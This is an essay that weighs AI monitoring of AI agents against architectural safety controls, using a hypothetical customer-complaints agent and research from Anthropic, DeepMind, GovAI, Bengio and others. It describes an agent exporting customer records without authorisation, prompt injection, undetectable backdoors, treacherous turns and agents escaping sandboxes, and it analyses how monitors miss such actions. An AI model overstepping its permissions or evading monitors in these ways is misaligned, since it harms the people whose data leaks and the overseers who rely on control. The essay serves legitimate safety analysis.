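# Whether AI Monitoring of Other AI Systems Can Replace Architectural Safety Controls

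## Monitoring and architectural control: what each one is

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that takes a goal in plain language, works out steps towards it and carries them out with software tools. It may search a database, run code, send messages or fill in web forms. Its developers have two broad ways to keep it from doing damage. They can monitor it, which means watching what it does and stepping in when something looks wrong, or they can use architectural controls, which means setting up its environment so that certain actions are impossible. AI systems now do a growing share of the monitoring, and some people argue that good enough monitoring would make many architectural controls unnecessary.

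Monitoring and architectural control are separate from alignment, which means training a model to behave well of its own accord. They are safeguards for when that training has not fully worked. In *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*, Kahn (2026) reports that Rohin Shah, who leads a safety and alignment team at Google DeepMind, gave roughly this reason for the company's plans, saying that something else has to limit the harm if alignment fails.

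### Definitions, and one agent to try them on

An AI monitor is an AI system that examines another AI system's actions, reasoning or internal states and reports or scores what it finds. Actions are the commands the agent sends to its tools. Reasoning is the chain of thought, the step-by-step text a model writes before it answers or acts. Internal states are patterns of activity inside the model's neural network. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) describes DeepMind's monitors as trusted AI systems that serve as "supervisors" of a working agent. The paper lists monitors separately from sandboxing, which it counts among the underlying traditional safeguards.

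A blocking monitor checks an action before it takes effect and can stop it, while an after-the-fact monitor reviews actions that have already happened. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how leading AI companies use after-the-fact monitoring on their internal agents. A separate model reads the transcript of an agent's actions and flags what looks suspicious, and human reviewers then decide whether it is worrying and what to do.

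An architectural control is a limit built into an AI system or its surroundings that makes an action impossible, or subject to permission, whatever the model outputs. One kind is containment, which keeps the system inside a set environment, such as a sandbox that is isolated from other systems and often has no internet access. Another is permissions, which determine which files, tools and accounts an agent can reach. Hardware controls are located in chips or data centres. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors, puts "least privilege" first among ten principles for managing agents. Least privilege is an old rule of computer security that a program should have only the access its task needs.

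Suppose a company uses an agent to handle complaints about late deliveries. The agent has an email tool, a customer database and a web browser. It takes 1,000 actions per task, which include looking up orders, checking the couriers' websites, writing to customers and correcting records. Around action 600, it prepares an email to an address outside the company and attaches the records of 4,000 customers.

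Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four causes of dangerous actions by Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and any of them could explain what happened here. The agent may have been overeager and sent the file because it would help a courier sort out the delays faster. It may have mistaken the address for an internal one. A web page may have contained planted instructions that hijacked the agent, an attack known as prompt injection. Or the model may have been misaligned and pursuing a goal of its own, which Anthropic said it was not seeing in practice at the time.

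A monitor reads the agent's log, finds that nobody asked for a bulk export, and raises an alarm. A blocking monitor stops the email from going out, while one that works after the fact raises the alarm when the records have already left. An architectural control works without interpreting the email. The company could let the email tool deliver only to the address on the complaint being handled, or have the database return one customer at a time. It could also remove the browser or limit it to the couriers' sites, which would cut off many planted instructions, though complaints can contain them too.

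The limit is a rule about a whole class of actions, which the company fixes before the task starts. The monitor judges individual actions in context. The rule that stops the leak also stops the agent from writing to a customer's lawyer. A good monitor would allow the message to the lawyer and block the one to the stranger, but a poor monitor would allow both.

Anthropic's engineers describe much the same trade-off. They call sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network breaks the isolation. Their own blocking monitor needs less upkeep but makes mistakes. On 10,000 real actions by agents that Anthropic employees were using, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. On a small set of 52 cases of overeager behaviour from actual work, it let 17% through, or about nine. If those rates carried over to the complaints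 agent, which is not guaranteed, the company would see about four wrong refusals per task and miss roughly one in six of the actions it most wanted to catch.

A blocking monitor also makes the two approaches somewhat harder to separate. The email tool must hold each message until the monitor approves it, and that checkpoint is itself an architectural control. The monitor can replace only the fixed rule that would otherwise apply there.

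### Why people cannot do all the watching

A human overseer may be enough for a chatbot that answers one question at a time, but agents produce far more to read. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) cites a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find the two birthplaces of US presidents that lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the raw log was 7,230 words long. A reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each of the complaints agent's actions would need more than eight hours per task. Large developers have even more to review. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI's system had monitored tens of millions of records of internal coding work in five months. Reading ten million such records at five minutes each would take about a thousand people working full time for those five months.

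Speed is a separate difficulty, because the useful time to stop an action is before it happens. The usual remedy is to make the agent pause and ask for permission, but users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The approval rate is weak evidence by itself because most of the requests are probably harmless, so the company also had a research vendor run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. The testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session the vendor replaced one ordinary prompt with a plainly dangerous command. Testers refused the command 13.6% of the time overall, about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

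There are reasons to discount this finding. Anthropic published the study to justify making its own monitor the default, and that monitor blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers worked in a practice environment where they had nothing of their own to lose, and each faced a single dangerous prompt. An engineer guarding a live payment system would presumably do better, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to such systems. But the decline over a session is hard to dismiss for an agent that takes 1,000 actions per task, even if only one action in ten triggers a prompt.

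Inattention is also more harmful than it was. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that "action" tools, which let agents edit files, run code or make payments, rose between November 2024 and February 2026 from 27% to 65% of the tools agents use.

The work itself can also be hard to check. Passi and Singh followed a biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine analyses. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off, by averaging each fly's speeds and then averaging across the group. The agent used data from a single fly to represent them all. By chance that fly was close to the group's average, so the results fell within the permitted error and the agent passed. The researchers found the fault only when they went back through the steps, and they recognised it only because they knew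 how to do such an analysis. A reviewer without that training would have missed it, because the file was tidy and the numbers were correct.

Developers have responded by handing much of the reading to other AI systems, which do not tire. Bengio and colleagues note that the leading companies increasingly use AI to oversee AI internally, including for safety evaluations. People still have to decide what an alarm means, and that work piles up too. Srikumar and Nguyen point to security centres, where analysts already sort through thousands of automated alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of staff report burnout.

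### Three claims that often travel together

"Monitoring can replace architectural controls" may mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence for the others.

The narrowest version is about software limits on a single agent. On this view, the company in the example could leave the browser open and the email tool unrestricted, because the monitor would catch the bad email. Something like this has begun to happen. Anthropic says that its customer Garner Health switched all 550 employees to the monitored mode and that Garner's development process "no longer depends on hand-curated command allowlists" (lists of pre-approved commands). This is one sentence in a vendor's announcement, with no before-and-after figures, and it concerns only one kind of limit. Srikumar and Nguyen give the general argument for monitoring, which is that limits depend on somebody predicting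 the failures, while monitoring is for the ones nobody predicted. That seems right as a reason to have monitors, but it doesn't follow that a company should drop its limits on the failures it *can* predict. Srikumar and Nguyen don't claim that it does, and they say that sandboxing and capability limits matter.

A much larger version of the claim concerns hardware controls on who may train and run powerful models. Bengio and colleagues describe mechanisms in chips that could give a regulator, or the other party to an international agreement, trustworthy statements about who is running what, where and how much. Such a statement is evidence, and it becomes part of a control only when permission to train or run a model depends on it. Even a perfect monitor at the complaints company would provide no information about a laboratory in another country that runs its own model without a monitor. For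 monitoring to replace these hardware controls, every large operator would have to run a monitor and outsiders would have to be able to check that it was running, which is close to what the hardware is meant to make possible. Results from coding agents provide little evidence about whether monitoring could replace controls of this kind.

The most modest claim is that monitoring can reduce how strict the other controls need to be. Shah and Flynn say that DeepMind grants agents permissions according to their verified behaviour, and they compare this to a driving instructor with a second set of pedals. The complaints company might start with a browser that reaches only the couriers' sites, open it to the wider web after some months of clean logs, and never relax the limit on outgoing email. Four Flynn, DeepMind's vice president of security and privacy, went further when he spoke to Kahn. He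 thinks permissions tied to a job role fit agents badly because one agent may do the work of several roles in an hour. He wants access that changes with the task, and a monitor that cuts it off when the agent behaves abnormally. Permissions would still be in place, and the monitor would help set how broad they are at a given moment.

### What replacement would require

For a monitor to take the place of a limit outright, five things have to be true.

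1. Sight: the monitor receives the evidence that matters. If the complaints agent's log leaves out what the browser sends, a monitor that reads the log cannot object to it.
2. Judgement: the monitor can tell a harmful action from a harmless one, including when the agent is more capable than the monitor.
3. Independence: the safeguards do not all fail for the same reason. A second monitor that misses the same emails as the first adds nothing. Nor is the monitor's own good behaviour a given, and Bengio and colleagues call the unverified alignment of AI overseers a core research gap.
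4. Power to stop: an alarm leads to a halt before the damage, which for an email means before it is sent.
5. Lower cost: the monitor, the computing it uses and the people who review its alarms cost less than the limit would, counting the useful work that the limit prevents.

Passi and Singh give a similar list for human overseers, who they say need knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention. They find that builders tend to provide for timely intervention, through pause buttons and approval prompts, but neglect knowledge and observation. A pause button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it, and the authority to block would be of little use to an AI monitor that has a poor view of the agent.

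For a single monitor, sight, judgement and the power to stop combine by multiplication:

P(harm stopped) = P(action seen) × P(recognised as harmful, if seen) × P(halted in time, if recognised)

Suppose the company's monitor covers 98% of actions, detects 83% of the harmful ones it covers, and halts 95% of those in time. The 83% is the rate in Anthropic's 52 cases, and the other two figures are invented for the example. The monitor would then stop about 77% of harmful actions. A correctly built limit on the email tool would stop every bulk export to a stranger's address through that tool, but it would not stop exports by other routes. Such limits can also be built incorrectly. In 2026, several AI agents reached the internet from environments that were supposed to contain them.

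Shah and Flynn track three quantities that roughly match the terms of the product: coverage (the share of activity that the monitors examine), recall (the share of misaligned behaviour that they catch) and time-to-response. Outsiders mostly cannot put numbers on these quantities. GovAI found that Anthropic had reported how often its after-the-fact monitors flag synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned model might do, but not how many of those flags reach a human reviewer after later filtering. OpenAI had reported that its monitor caught everything employees flagged on their own. GovAI points out that this is weak evidence of the monitor's recall if employees notice only the obvious cases.

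## The case for using AI to watch AI

Developers hand the reading to AI systems because there is too much of it for people, but the argument for doing so is older than today's agents. In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, Etzioni and Etzioni (2016) proposed programs called AI Guardians. Self-driving cars were one of their main examples. A car that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may learn from human drivers to break the speed limit. No person could follow such changes as they happened, so a second AI system in the car would check that its learning did not lead it to break the law.

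The Etzionis also favored using an AI because learning systems had become opaque, sometimes even to their own programmers, and were making more and more choices without asking anyone. They imagined other guardians too. One would work out why a firm's drones kept crashing, another would audit the treatments that hospital software recommends, and an "enforcer" could suspend a military contractor's clearance if the contractor ignored warnings about break-ins.

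They did not want the guardians to be strict, because the systems under supervision needed "a great degree of latitude" to learn from experience. That latitude is still the main attraction of monitoring over fixed limits. They also thought that a guardian need not be more intelligent than the system it oversees, as long as that system cannot outwit it. They compared it to a household circuit breaker, which is reliable and far simpler than the wiring and appliances it protects. The comparison is odd, because a circuit breaker cuts the current above a fixed level whatever the appliances are doing, which makes it much closer to an architectural control than to a monitor. A guardian that has to judge whether a car is driving lawfully cannot be that simple.

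### Human limits and computational limits

Yampolskiy (2024), in *On monitorability of AI*, argues that nobody can reliably monitor advanced AI, and his arguments are a good test of how much changes when the monitor is itself an AI. He uses "monitorability" in a demanding sense. It usually means how well an observer can tell what a system is doing. For Yampolskiy it is the ability to predict a system's advanced capabilities before they appear, which he writes as a function:

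M(A): I → P(U)

Here A is the AI system, I is the set of inputs it might receive, and U is the set of advanced capabilities it might show. The prediction is an element of P(U), the set of all subsets of U, because an input might bring out several capabilities or none. High monitorability means accurately predicting, for every input, which capabilities A will show.

Monitoring the complaints agent is easier than predicting what its model can do. The monitor has to detect a bad email when the agent tries to send one, not determine in advance whether the model is capable of, say, forging a courier's invoice. So a proof that prediction is impossible would not by itself show that a blocking monitor is useless.

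Yampolskiy gives more than a dozen arguments, and several of them rest on human limitations. People react much more slowly than software and do not live long enough to watch a process that runs for centuries. They may also fail to understand a plan built on options no human would think of.

Other arguments concern computation and would hold for any observer. One is emergence, in which a system can develop new abilities that nobody designed or tested for. Another is computational irreducibility, Stephen Wolfram's idea that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to run them step by step. Yampolskiy also cites a 2022 result by Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues on backdoors, which are hidden triggers that a malicious developer plants in a model. In the strongest version of the result, an inspector with full access to the model's code still cannot tell whether the model contains a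 backdoor.

These arguments are not equally strong. The backdoor result is a proof, but it concerns a developer who sets out to cheat. Irreducibility is a general idea, and Yampolskiy does not show that it applies to the specific questions a monitor has to answer. A chess program's next move may be hard to predict, but the program certainly cannot send email if its computer has no network connection. The emergence argument is partly a matter of definition, since Yampolskiy says that emergent properties "by definition" escape detection in advance. He mentions research suggesting that smaller models already contain the beginnings of such abilities, but replies that this doesn't help with abilities nobody thinks to test for.

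Deception doesn't fit neatly into either group. Yampolskiy borrows the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates until it is strong enough to stop. He adds that a system may behave differently when it detects monitoring, as Volkswagen's engines did when they cut emissions only during tests. How serious this is depends on how the monitor's abilities compare with those of the system it watches, whether the monitor is a human or an AI.

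Yampolskiy says his conclusion covers AI monitors, and some of his points apply specifically to them. A narrow monitor may lack the breadth to understand a general system, and the computing needed to watch very large numbers of agents may cost too much. His most difficult point for supporters of AI monitors is that the monitors themselves become hard to understand and control if developers make them ever more capable to keep up with ever more capable agents.

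### The immune-system argument

A 2026 argument for AI monitoring starts from the premise that all of Yampolskiy's results are correct. If thousands of AI agents trade, negotiate and work together in real time, perfect monitoring may be impossible. Imperfect monitoring could still be worth having, just as an immune system is worth having even though it misses new viruses and sometimes attacks the body. The argument then divides Yampolskiy's points into three tiers, according to what happens to each when an AI does the monitoring.

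The argument's first tier covers the obstacles that AI monitoring would remove, an estimated third of the total. Most involve speed and volume, and an AI monitor can read as fast as an agent writes. This is the strongest part of the case, and Anthropic's comparison of its monitor with human testers is consistent with it. But the tier also includes human comprehension, which seems too optimistic, because a monitor can read 1,000 actions in minutes and still misunderstand action 600. Comprehension belongs in the second tier because it depends on how capable the monitor is, and more computing power only makes it read faster.

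The second tier holds the obstacles that shrink when an AI does the monitoring, chiefly the gap in ability and the opacity of neural networks. Developers can't make people much cleverer, but they can choose how capable a monitor is. A capable monitor may also make some sense of patterns inside another network that humans can't interpret. This helps with most agents in use, because a company can use a stronger model to watch a cheaper one. It helps much less with a laboratory's newest system. No stronger model exists to watch the most capable one, so the monitor must be weaker or about as strong, perhaps a copy with the same faults.

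The third tier covers the remaining obstacles: emergent abilities, irreducibility, undetectable backdoors and the treacherous turn. The claim is that AI monitors cope with these far better than people do, even though they cannot remove them. People might take weeks to notice that a system has acquired a new ability, whereas an AI monitor could register the change in its behaviour within milliseconds. A monitor may also notice something strange when somebody triggers a backdoor that no inspector could find. And a system planning a treacherous turn has to keep all its visible behaviour looking normal until it acts.

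This improvement is claimed to be orders of magnitude, without supporting measurements, and its value depends heavily on how the harm unfolds. If an agent is copying itself from machine to machine over several hours, detection within milliseconds would help a lot. If a backdoor makes the complaints agent send one email, sending it completes the harm, so only a monitor that can block the email first would help.

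Two design changes follow from the sorting. The first is to rely less on predicting what a system might do and more on detecting what it does. Monitors would watch behaviour continuously, flag departures from the usual pattern and trigger a response once those departures pass a threshold. This avoids much of Yampolskiy's argument, which is mainly about prediction, but the monitors need a reliable baseline of normal behaviour. An agent will look abnormal when it starts a new kind of legitimate work, and the monitors may miss bad behaviour that was there from the start because it is part of the baseline.

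The second change replaces the single monitor with a network of agents that watch one another. When enough of them flag the same agent, the network slows it down, isolates it or shuts it off. This is meant to avoid the escalation that Yampolskiy describes, because no agent has to be smarter than all the others. Each additional monitor is also supposed to multiply the difficulty of deceiving the network, but this is true only to the extent that the monitors fail independently.

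The network still depends on architectural controls. It can isolate an agent only if somebody has already built a way to cut the agent's connection or cancel its passwords, and that mechanism must work whatever the agent does. The biological comparison supports this. Skin keeps most microbes out without recognising any of them, and people with severe burns are prone to infection largely because they have lost that barrier.

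In the immune-system argument, the standards for what counts as misbehaviour should also come from AI systems' dealings with one another, since human values conflict and change. AI systems would supposedly have good reason to avoid conflict, because they can copy and share information almost effortlessly and so have less to compete over. This is the most speculative part of the argument, and it would not suit the complaints company. Whether 4,000 customer records may go to a stranger is for the company and the law to decide, but a society of agents could easily come to regard sharing the file as cooperative.

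### A monitor without goals

The network is one way of dealing with monitors that nobody can fully trust. Another is to build a monitor that has no goals, which is what Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and founder of the Montreal non-profit LawZero, wants to do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls this monitor Scientist AI. It would explain observations and estimate how likely statements are to be true, but it would not act to bring anything about. One of its three proposed uses is as a guardrail, which would make it a blocking monitor. When an agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause particular kinds of harm, and the surrounding software refuses the action if the estimate exceeds a limit set by people.

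The proposal addresses a concern about using an ordinary language model to monitor other AI systems. Such a model first learns to imitate human writing and may pick up human drives in the process. Developers then reward it for answers that people like. Either step could leave the model with aims of its own, which might give it a reason to let a harmful action through.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing both steps. The first change is to label the training text so that the model learns to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true". Applied to the complaints agent, this would ideally mean that the guardrail treats a web page's instruction to export the records as a fact about the page that it has to explain, and has no reason to obey it. The second change is to make training depend only on a fixed set of data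 and the model's starting assumptions, and never on what happens after the model gives an answer, so that the model isn't rewarded for changing the world through its predictions.

Their rule for the veto compares the risk of acting with the risk of doing nothing. If p₁ is the probability of harm when the system goes ahead and p₀ the probability when it abstains, it withholds the output when

ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α

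where α is the threshold. Suppose that sending an email raises the chance of a data leak from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. The left side is then about 4.6, and a threshold of 3 would stop the email. The comparison keeps the guardrail from blocking actions merely because the world is already dangerous. It measures relative risk, however, and that can mislead. An action that raises the chance of a leak from 30% to 60% scores only about 1.25 and would pass the same threshold, although it adds far more risk. A careful builder would probably want a cap on the absolute probability as well, as in the 2025 proposal.

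The safety argument is that a guardrail would usually have to underestimate danger on many separate questions, in a coordinated way, to let serious harm through. Bengio and colleagues argue that very few of the possible predictors behave like this and that nothing in the training pushes towards those few. From these assumptions they prove that the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor is small. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press release for the paper, calls the probability "extremely small". The actual probability depends on how rare dangerous predictors are, and the paper gives reasons to think they are rare but does not count them.

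The 2025 paper claims that more computing power would make Scientist AI both safer and more accurate, because its training has a single best solution and extra computing power brings the model closer to it. If this argument holds, making the monitor stronger would not make it more dangerous, which would also respond to Yampolskiy's worry about escalation.

But the 2026 argument covers only hidden goals. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing, as well as people's misuse of an honest predictor. They also define safety relative to what the available evidence supports, which may differ from the truth. A guardrail without access to the company's list of couriers could honestly classify a stranger's address as harmless. Of the five conditions for replacement, the proof bears on whether the monitor is itself well behaved, and much less on whether it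 sees enough or judges correctly.

Small mistakes also add up. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, a 2024 forerunner of the guardrail, tested several versions in a toy simulation in which an agent repeatedly chooses between options, some of which can kill it. One version was given the true probability of harm. It kept deaths near zero when the threshold was strict enough, but at a threshold of 10% the agent died often. A version that had to learn the probabilities also avoided all deaths at strict thresholds, though the agent generally earned less reward than it did with the version given the true probability.

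If an agent took 1,000 actions per task, each with a 0.1% risk of harm, and the guardrail allowed them all, the chance of at least one harm during the task would be about 63%. To keep that chance to 1%, the guardrail would have to refuse any action with a risk above about 1 in 100,000. This is a worst case, since most of the complaints agent's actions carry almost no risk, but it shows how finely a guardrail may have to distinguish between very small probabilities.

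Scientist AI is not yet ready to monitor other AI systems. At LawZero's launch in June 2025, TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reported funding of $30 million and a team of just over a dozen. Bengio said at the time that the guardrail must be "at least as smart" as the agent it watches, which implies training it on the scale of the leading models. The July 2026 paper gives requirements for the labelling stage but no finished algorithm. In September 2026, Canada and Germany put in C$300 million, part of it for computing, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. That November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described a system under construction. Neither the toy simulation nor the proof provides a catch rate to compare with Anthropic's figures.

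*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises another problem with requiring the guardrail to match the agent. If a trustworthy system is as capable as the untrusted agent and costs about as much to run, why use the untrusted agent at all? If it is less capable, the paper's theorems imply that it cannot reliably block every harmful prompt. Bengio's group can accept much of the first point. In their 2026 design, separate code that people can audit takes the actions and the predictor checks each step, so a company could build its complaints agent that way from the start. The paper also objects that carrying out an action may sometimes be the only way to find out how harmful it is. That objection is harder to meet because an honest guardrail would not help, though trying the action in a sandbox first might.

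### From "better" to "enough"

Almost none of these proposals calls for removing structural limits. The Etzionis wanted every system, including the guardians, to have an off switch, with people as the final authority. Yampolskiy lists AI systems that monitor one another among several partial remedies that he says do not solve the problem. He quotes one design, from the researcher Alexey Turchin, in which a simple AI looks for abnormal behaviour in a more powerful one. Turchin wants the monitor kept out of the main system's reach and perhaps hardwired into separate equipment, so an architectural control would be needed to protect the monitor itself.

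In 2025, Bengio and colleagues listed the guardrail alongside limits on an agent's knowledge, the scope of its actions and how far ahead it can plan. Bengio also does not treat a technical fix as sufficient. In October 2026 he joined some 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

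Emre Kazim, co-founder of the AI governance company Holistic AI, wrote in SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It’s time for AI to oversee AI* (2026) that the only sustainable path is to "let AI govern AI". He has a commercial interest in that path, but he still asks companies to define when an agent may act alone, when it must ask a person and when it must halt automatically. His proposal is therefore narrower than the slogan suggests. He wants AI to replace the human reviewer who checks decisions one at a time. The immune-system argument is broader than the others because it involves replacing human standards as well as human monitors, but it does not include the claim that a network of monitors could do without containment.

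Someone who does want to drop the limits cannot get there from these arguments alone. They compare an AI monitor with a human one, or an imperfect defence with none, and on both comparisons the AI monitor probably wins. The complaints company needs a different comparison before it lifts the restriction on outgoing email, namely the monitor alone against the monitor together with the restriction. The harm that removal would add is roughly

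extra leaks = N × m × b

where N is the number of attempted leaks, m is the share that the monitor misses, and b is the share of those missed that the restriction would have stopped.

Suppose there are 200 attempts a year and the restriction would stop 90% of those that get past the monitor. Both figures are invented. If human reviewers miss 86% of the attempts, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, lifting the restriction would add about 155 leaks a year. If an AI monitor misses 11%, as Anthropic's did on the same commands, lifting it would add about 20. The restriction is therefore much less valuable with the AI monitor in place. Whether the company should accept 20 more leaks a year depends on how much work it loses to the restriction, and on whether 90% is close to the true figure. If the agent could easily send the records by some other route, the true figure might be close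 to zero, and lifting the restriction would add few leaks.

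## Limits built into software: isolation, permissions and checkpoints

How well the restriction on outgoing email protects the records depends on whether the agent has another way to get them out. Each limit leaves some route open, so the company has to combine several to close the other routes.

The company could start by isolating the complaints agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own files and memory, that has no general internet connection. Code the agent writes may wreck the virtual machine, but it can't reach the payroll server or an outside website. The agent needs some connection to handle complaints, so the company adds a single link to a gateway program outside the machine.

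The gateway blocks traffic to any destination that is not on its allowlist, which contains the couriers' tracking sites, the customer database and the mail service. The allowlist is a coarse control because it restricts where traffic goes, not what the traffic contains. Even looking up a parcel on a courier's site sends some information to that site.

Narrow credentials limit what the agent can do in the systems it reaches. When the agent opens complaint 4417, the company gives it a token instead of a password for the whole database. The token lets it read one customer's record and expires after an hour. If the agent asks for 4,000 records, the database returns an error.

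Finally, the company separates the code that proposes an action from the code that performs it. The agent fills in a structured request, with fields for the recipient, the text and any attachments, and passes it to a checkpoint, a separate program that holds the mail password, which the agent doesn't have. The checkpoint compares the recipient with the address on complaint 4417 and sends the message only if they match.

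At action 600 the agent now fails to collect the records. If it had them anyway, the checkpoint would reject the stranger's address and the gateway would block a direct connection. These limits work the same way whether the agent is overeager, mistaken, hijacked or misaligned. But they would all allow an email that promises the right customer a refund she isn't owed.

Commercial products already use this arrangement. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the software vendor Coralogix, describes a checkpoint between the agent and its tools that checks the agent's identity, the target and the sensitivity of the data. It can let read-only queries run automatically, require approval for changes and block destructive actions. He says requiring human approval for every action on live systems made agents nearly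 useless during incidents.

### What a checkpoint has to be like

The checkpoint is much older than AI agents. In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it asked a panel of experts how to make that safe. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the panel's conclusions. The panel assumed a malicious user who already had a valid account and could run any program, whereas earlier defences had concentrated on keeping intruders out. An AI agent that writes its own code is in a similar position to that user, whether or not it is malicious.

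The panel recommended building on the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what it may do. Anderson drew the list as a table, with users and programs down the side, the things they might use along the top, and the permitted operations in the cells. The mechanism must meet three conditions:

1. Nobody can tamper with it. If a program could alter the mechanism, its verdicts would be worthless.
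2. Every access goes through it. Any program that is exempt becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same standard.
3. It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly and that nothing bypasses it.

Anderson used these conditions to explain why an existing Honeywell system was insecure. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check switched off, even when it was acting for a user. The operating system could not itself qualify as the reference monitor, because it and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

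A checkpoint that compares two email addresses can meet all three conditions. An AI monitor in the same position can meet the second if the company gives the agent no way round it. It currently fails the third, because nobody can completely analyse a large language model with billions of parameters. It may also fail the first, because it reads text written by the agent or a stranger, and that text might change its verdict even if nobody has touched its code.

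An AI monitor can still be useful, but the company has to rely on measured catch rates instead of a proof. Anderson explained why testing is a weaker basis for trust than proof. Expert teams were already trying to break into government computers, and every known attempt had succeeded. Had a team failed, he argued, the system's security would still have been unknown, because another team might have found a flaw.

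The reference monitor also depends on things outside it, including working hardware and a reliable way to identify users. Agents complicate identification. The real complaints agent, using a valid token, may request an export of records because a web page contained instructions to do so. Checking the agent's identity would not stop that request, so the protection comes from limiting what the token allows.

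### What a checkpoint can enforce

Even a perfect reference monitor can enforce only certain kinds of rule. In 2000, the Cornell computer scientist Fred Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which ones. He considered mechanisms that watch a program's steps and halt it just before it breaks a rule. If σ is a run of the program and ok(σ) means that the run is acceptable, an enforceable rule must have three features:

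- Each run passes or fails on its own. The program obeys the rule exactly when ok(σ) is true for every run σ it could produce.
- Later good behaviour cannot repair a violation. If ok(τ) is false for a partial run τ, it stays false however τ continues.
- Every violation occurs at a definite point. If ok(σ) is false, it is already false for the first i steps of σ, for some finite i.

Rules with these features are called "safety properties" in computer science, meaning that some specified bad thing never happens. An example is "Never email an address that is not on the complaint". "Answer every complaint eventually" is not a safety property, because an unanswered complaint could still be answered later, so there is no moment at which to intervene. A 48-hour deadline creates one, but the checkpoint still can't enforce it, because stopping the agent doesn't keep the deadline from passing.

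The rule "No email reveals anything about another customer" fails for a different reason. Whether an email reveals something depends partly on what the agent would have written if the other customer's record had been different, and a single run can't show that. The usual solution is a stricter rule that is easier to check. Schneider's example forbids a program to send any message after it has read a file, so the mechanism only has to record whether the program has read one. The company could similarly forbid all email once the agent has opened a second customer's record. That would prevent the leak but also stop the agent from replying to a couple who complained separately about the same parcel. Schneider also points out that the rule works only if its author has identified every way of sending a message, including obscure ones.

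Six years later, *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, corrected part of this result. Schneider's class of rules is an upper limit, since it includes some that no run-time monitor can enforce in practice. The paper also separated two causes of failure that people often confuse. A mechanism may be unable to observe the relevant events, in which case no other mechanism with the same view will do better. Or it may observe them but lack the computing power to reach a verdict, in which case a better mechanism might succeed. These causes correspond roughly to two of the five conditions for replacement, sight and judgement, and making an AI monitor more capable helps only with judgement.

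Hamlen and his co-authors also describe a rule that no run-time monitor can enforce but that is easy to satisfy by modifying the program. Suppose an untrusted program must not find out that a certain file exists. No general method can determine whether a program's behaviour depends on the file, but changing the program so that its directory listings omit the file ensures that it doesn't. The change has no effect on the behaviour of a program that would have ignored the file anyway.

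The database token works similarly. If the agent starts each complaint with an empty memory and receives only one customer's record, nobody has to judge whether its email reveals another customer's data. Limiting access can remove the need for a difficult judgement, which even a very good monitor can't do.

### McCann's two boundaries

In *The Two Boundaries*, McCann (2026) concludes more broadly that attempts to govern agents by examining their behaviour must leave gaps. He has a commercial interest in this argument because he works at Mashin, Inc., whose GitHub account hosts the formal proofs behind it.

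His first boundary encloses everything a system can do, and his second encloses everything that its rules, filters and monitors cover. If E is the first set and G is the second, there are three regions:

- E ∩ G contains the actions that are possible and covered.
- E \ G contains the actions that are possible but not covered, which is where incidents happen.
- G \ E contains rules about things the system cannot do. McCann calls this "theater" because such rules may reassure people without preventing anything.

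McCann's example closely resembles the complaints agent. Its agent has email, a database and a browser, and a filter checks its outgoing emails. Data can still leave through the browser, which the filter doesn't cover. The filter also looks for credit card numbers, which the agent has no way to obtain. McCann argues that the two boundaries diverge because different teams maintain them on different schedules, and because agents combine tools in ways nobody planned. Another filter covers a little more of E and usually adds some theater.

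He then argues that this gap is more than bad engineering, using a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose a tool could always predict correctly whether a program will email the customer records. For any program X that sends no email, a programmer could write a new program that runs X and then emails the records. The new program would send the email only if X finishes, so the tool's prediction would reveal whether X ever finishes. Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for all programs, so the tool cannot exist.

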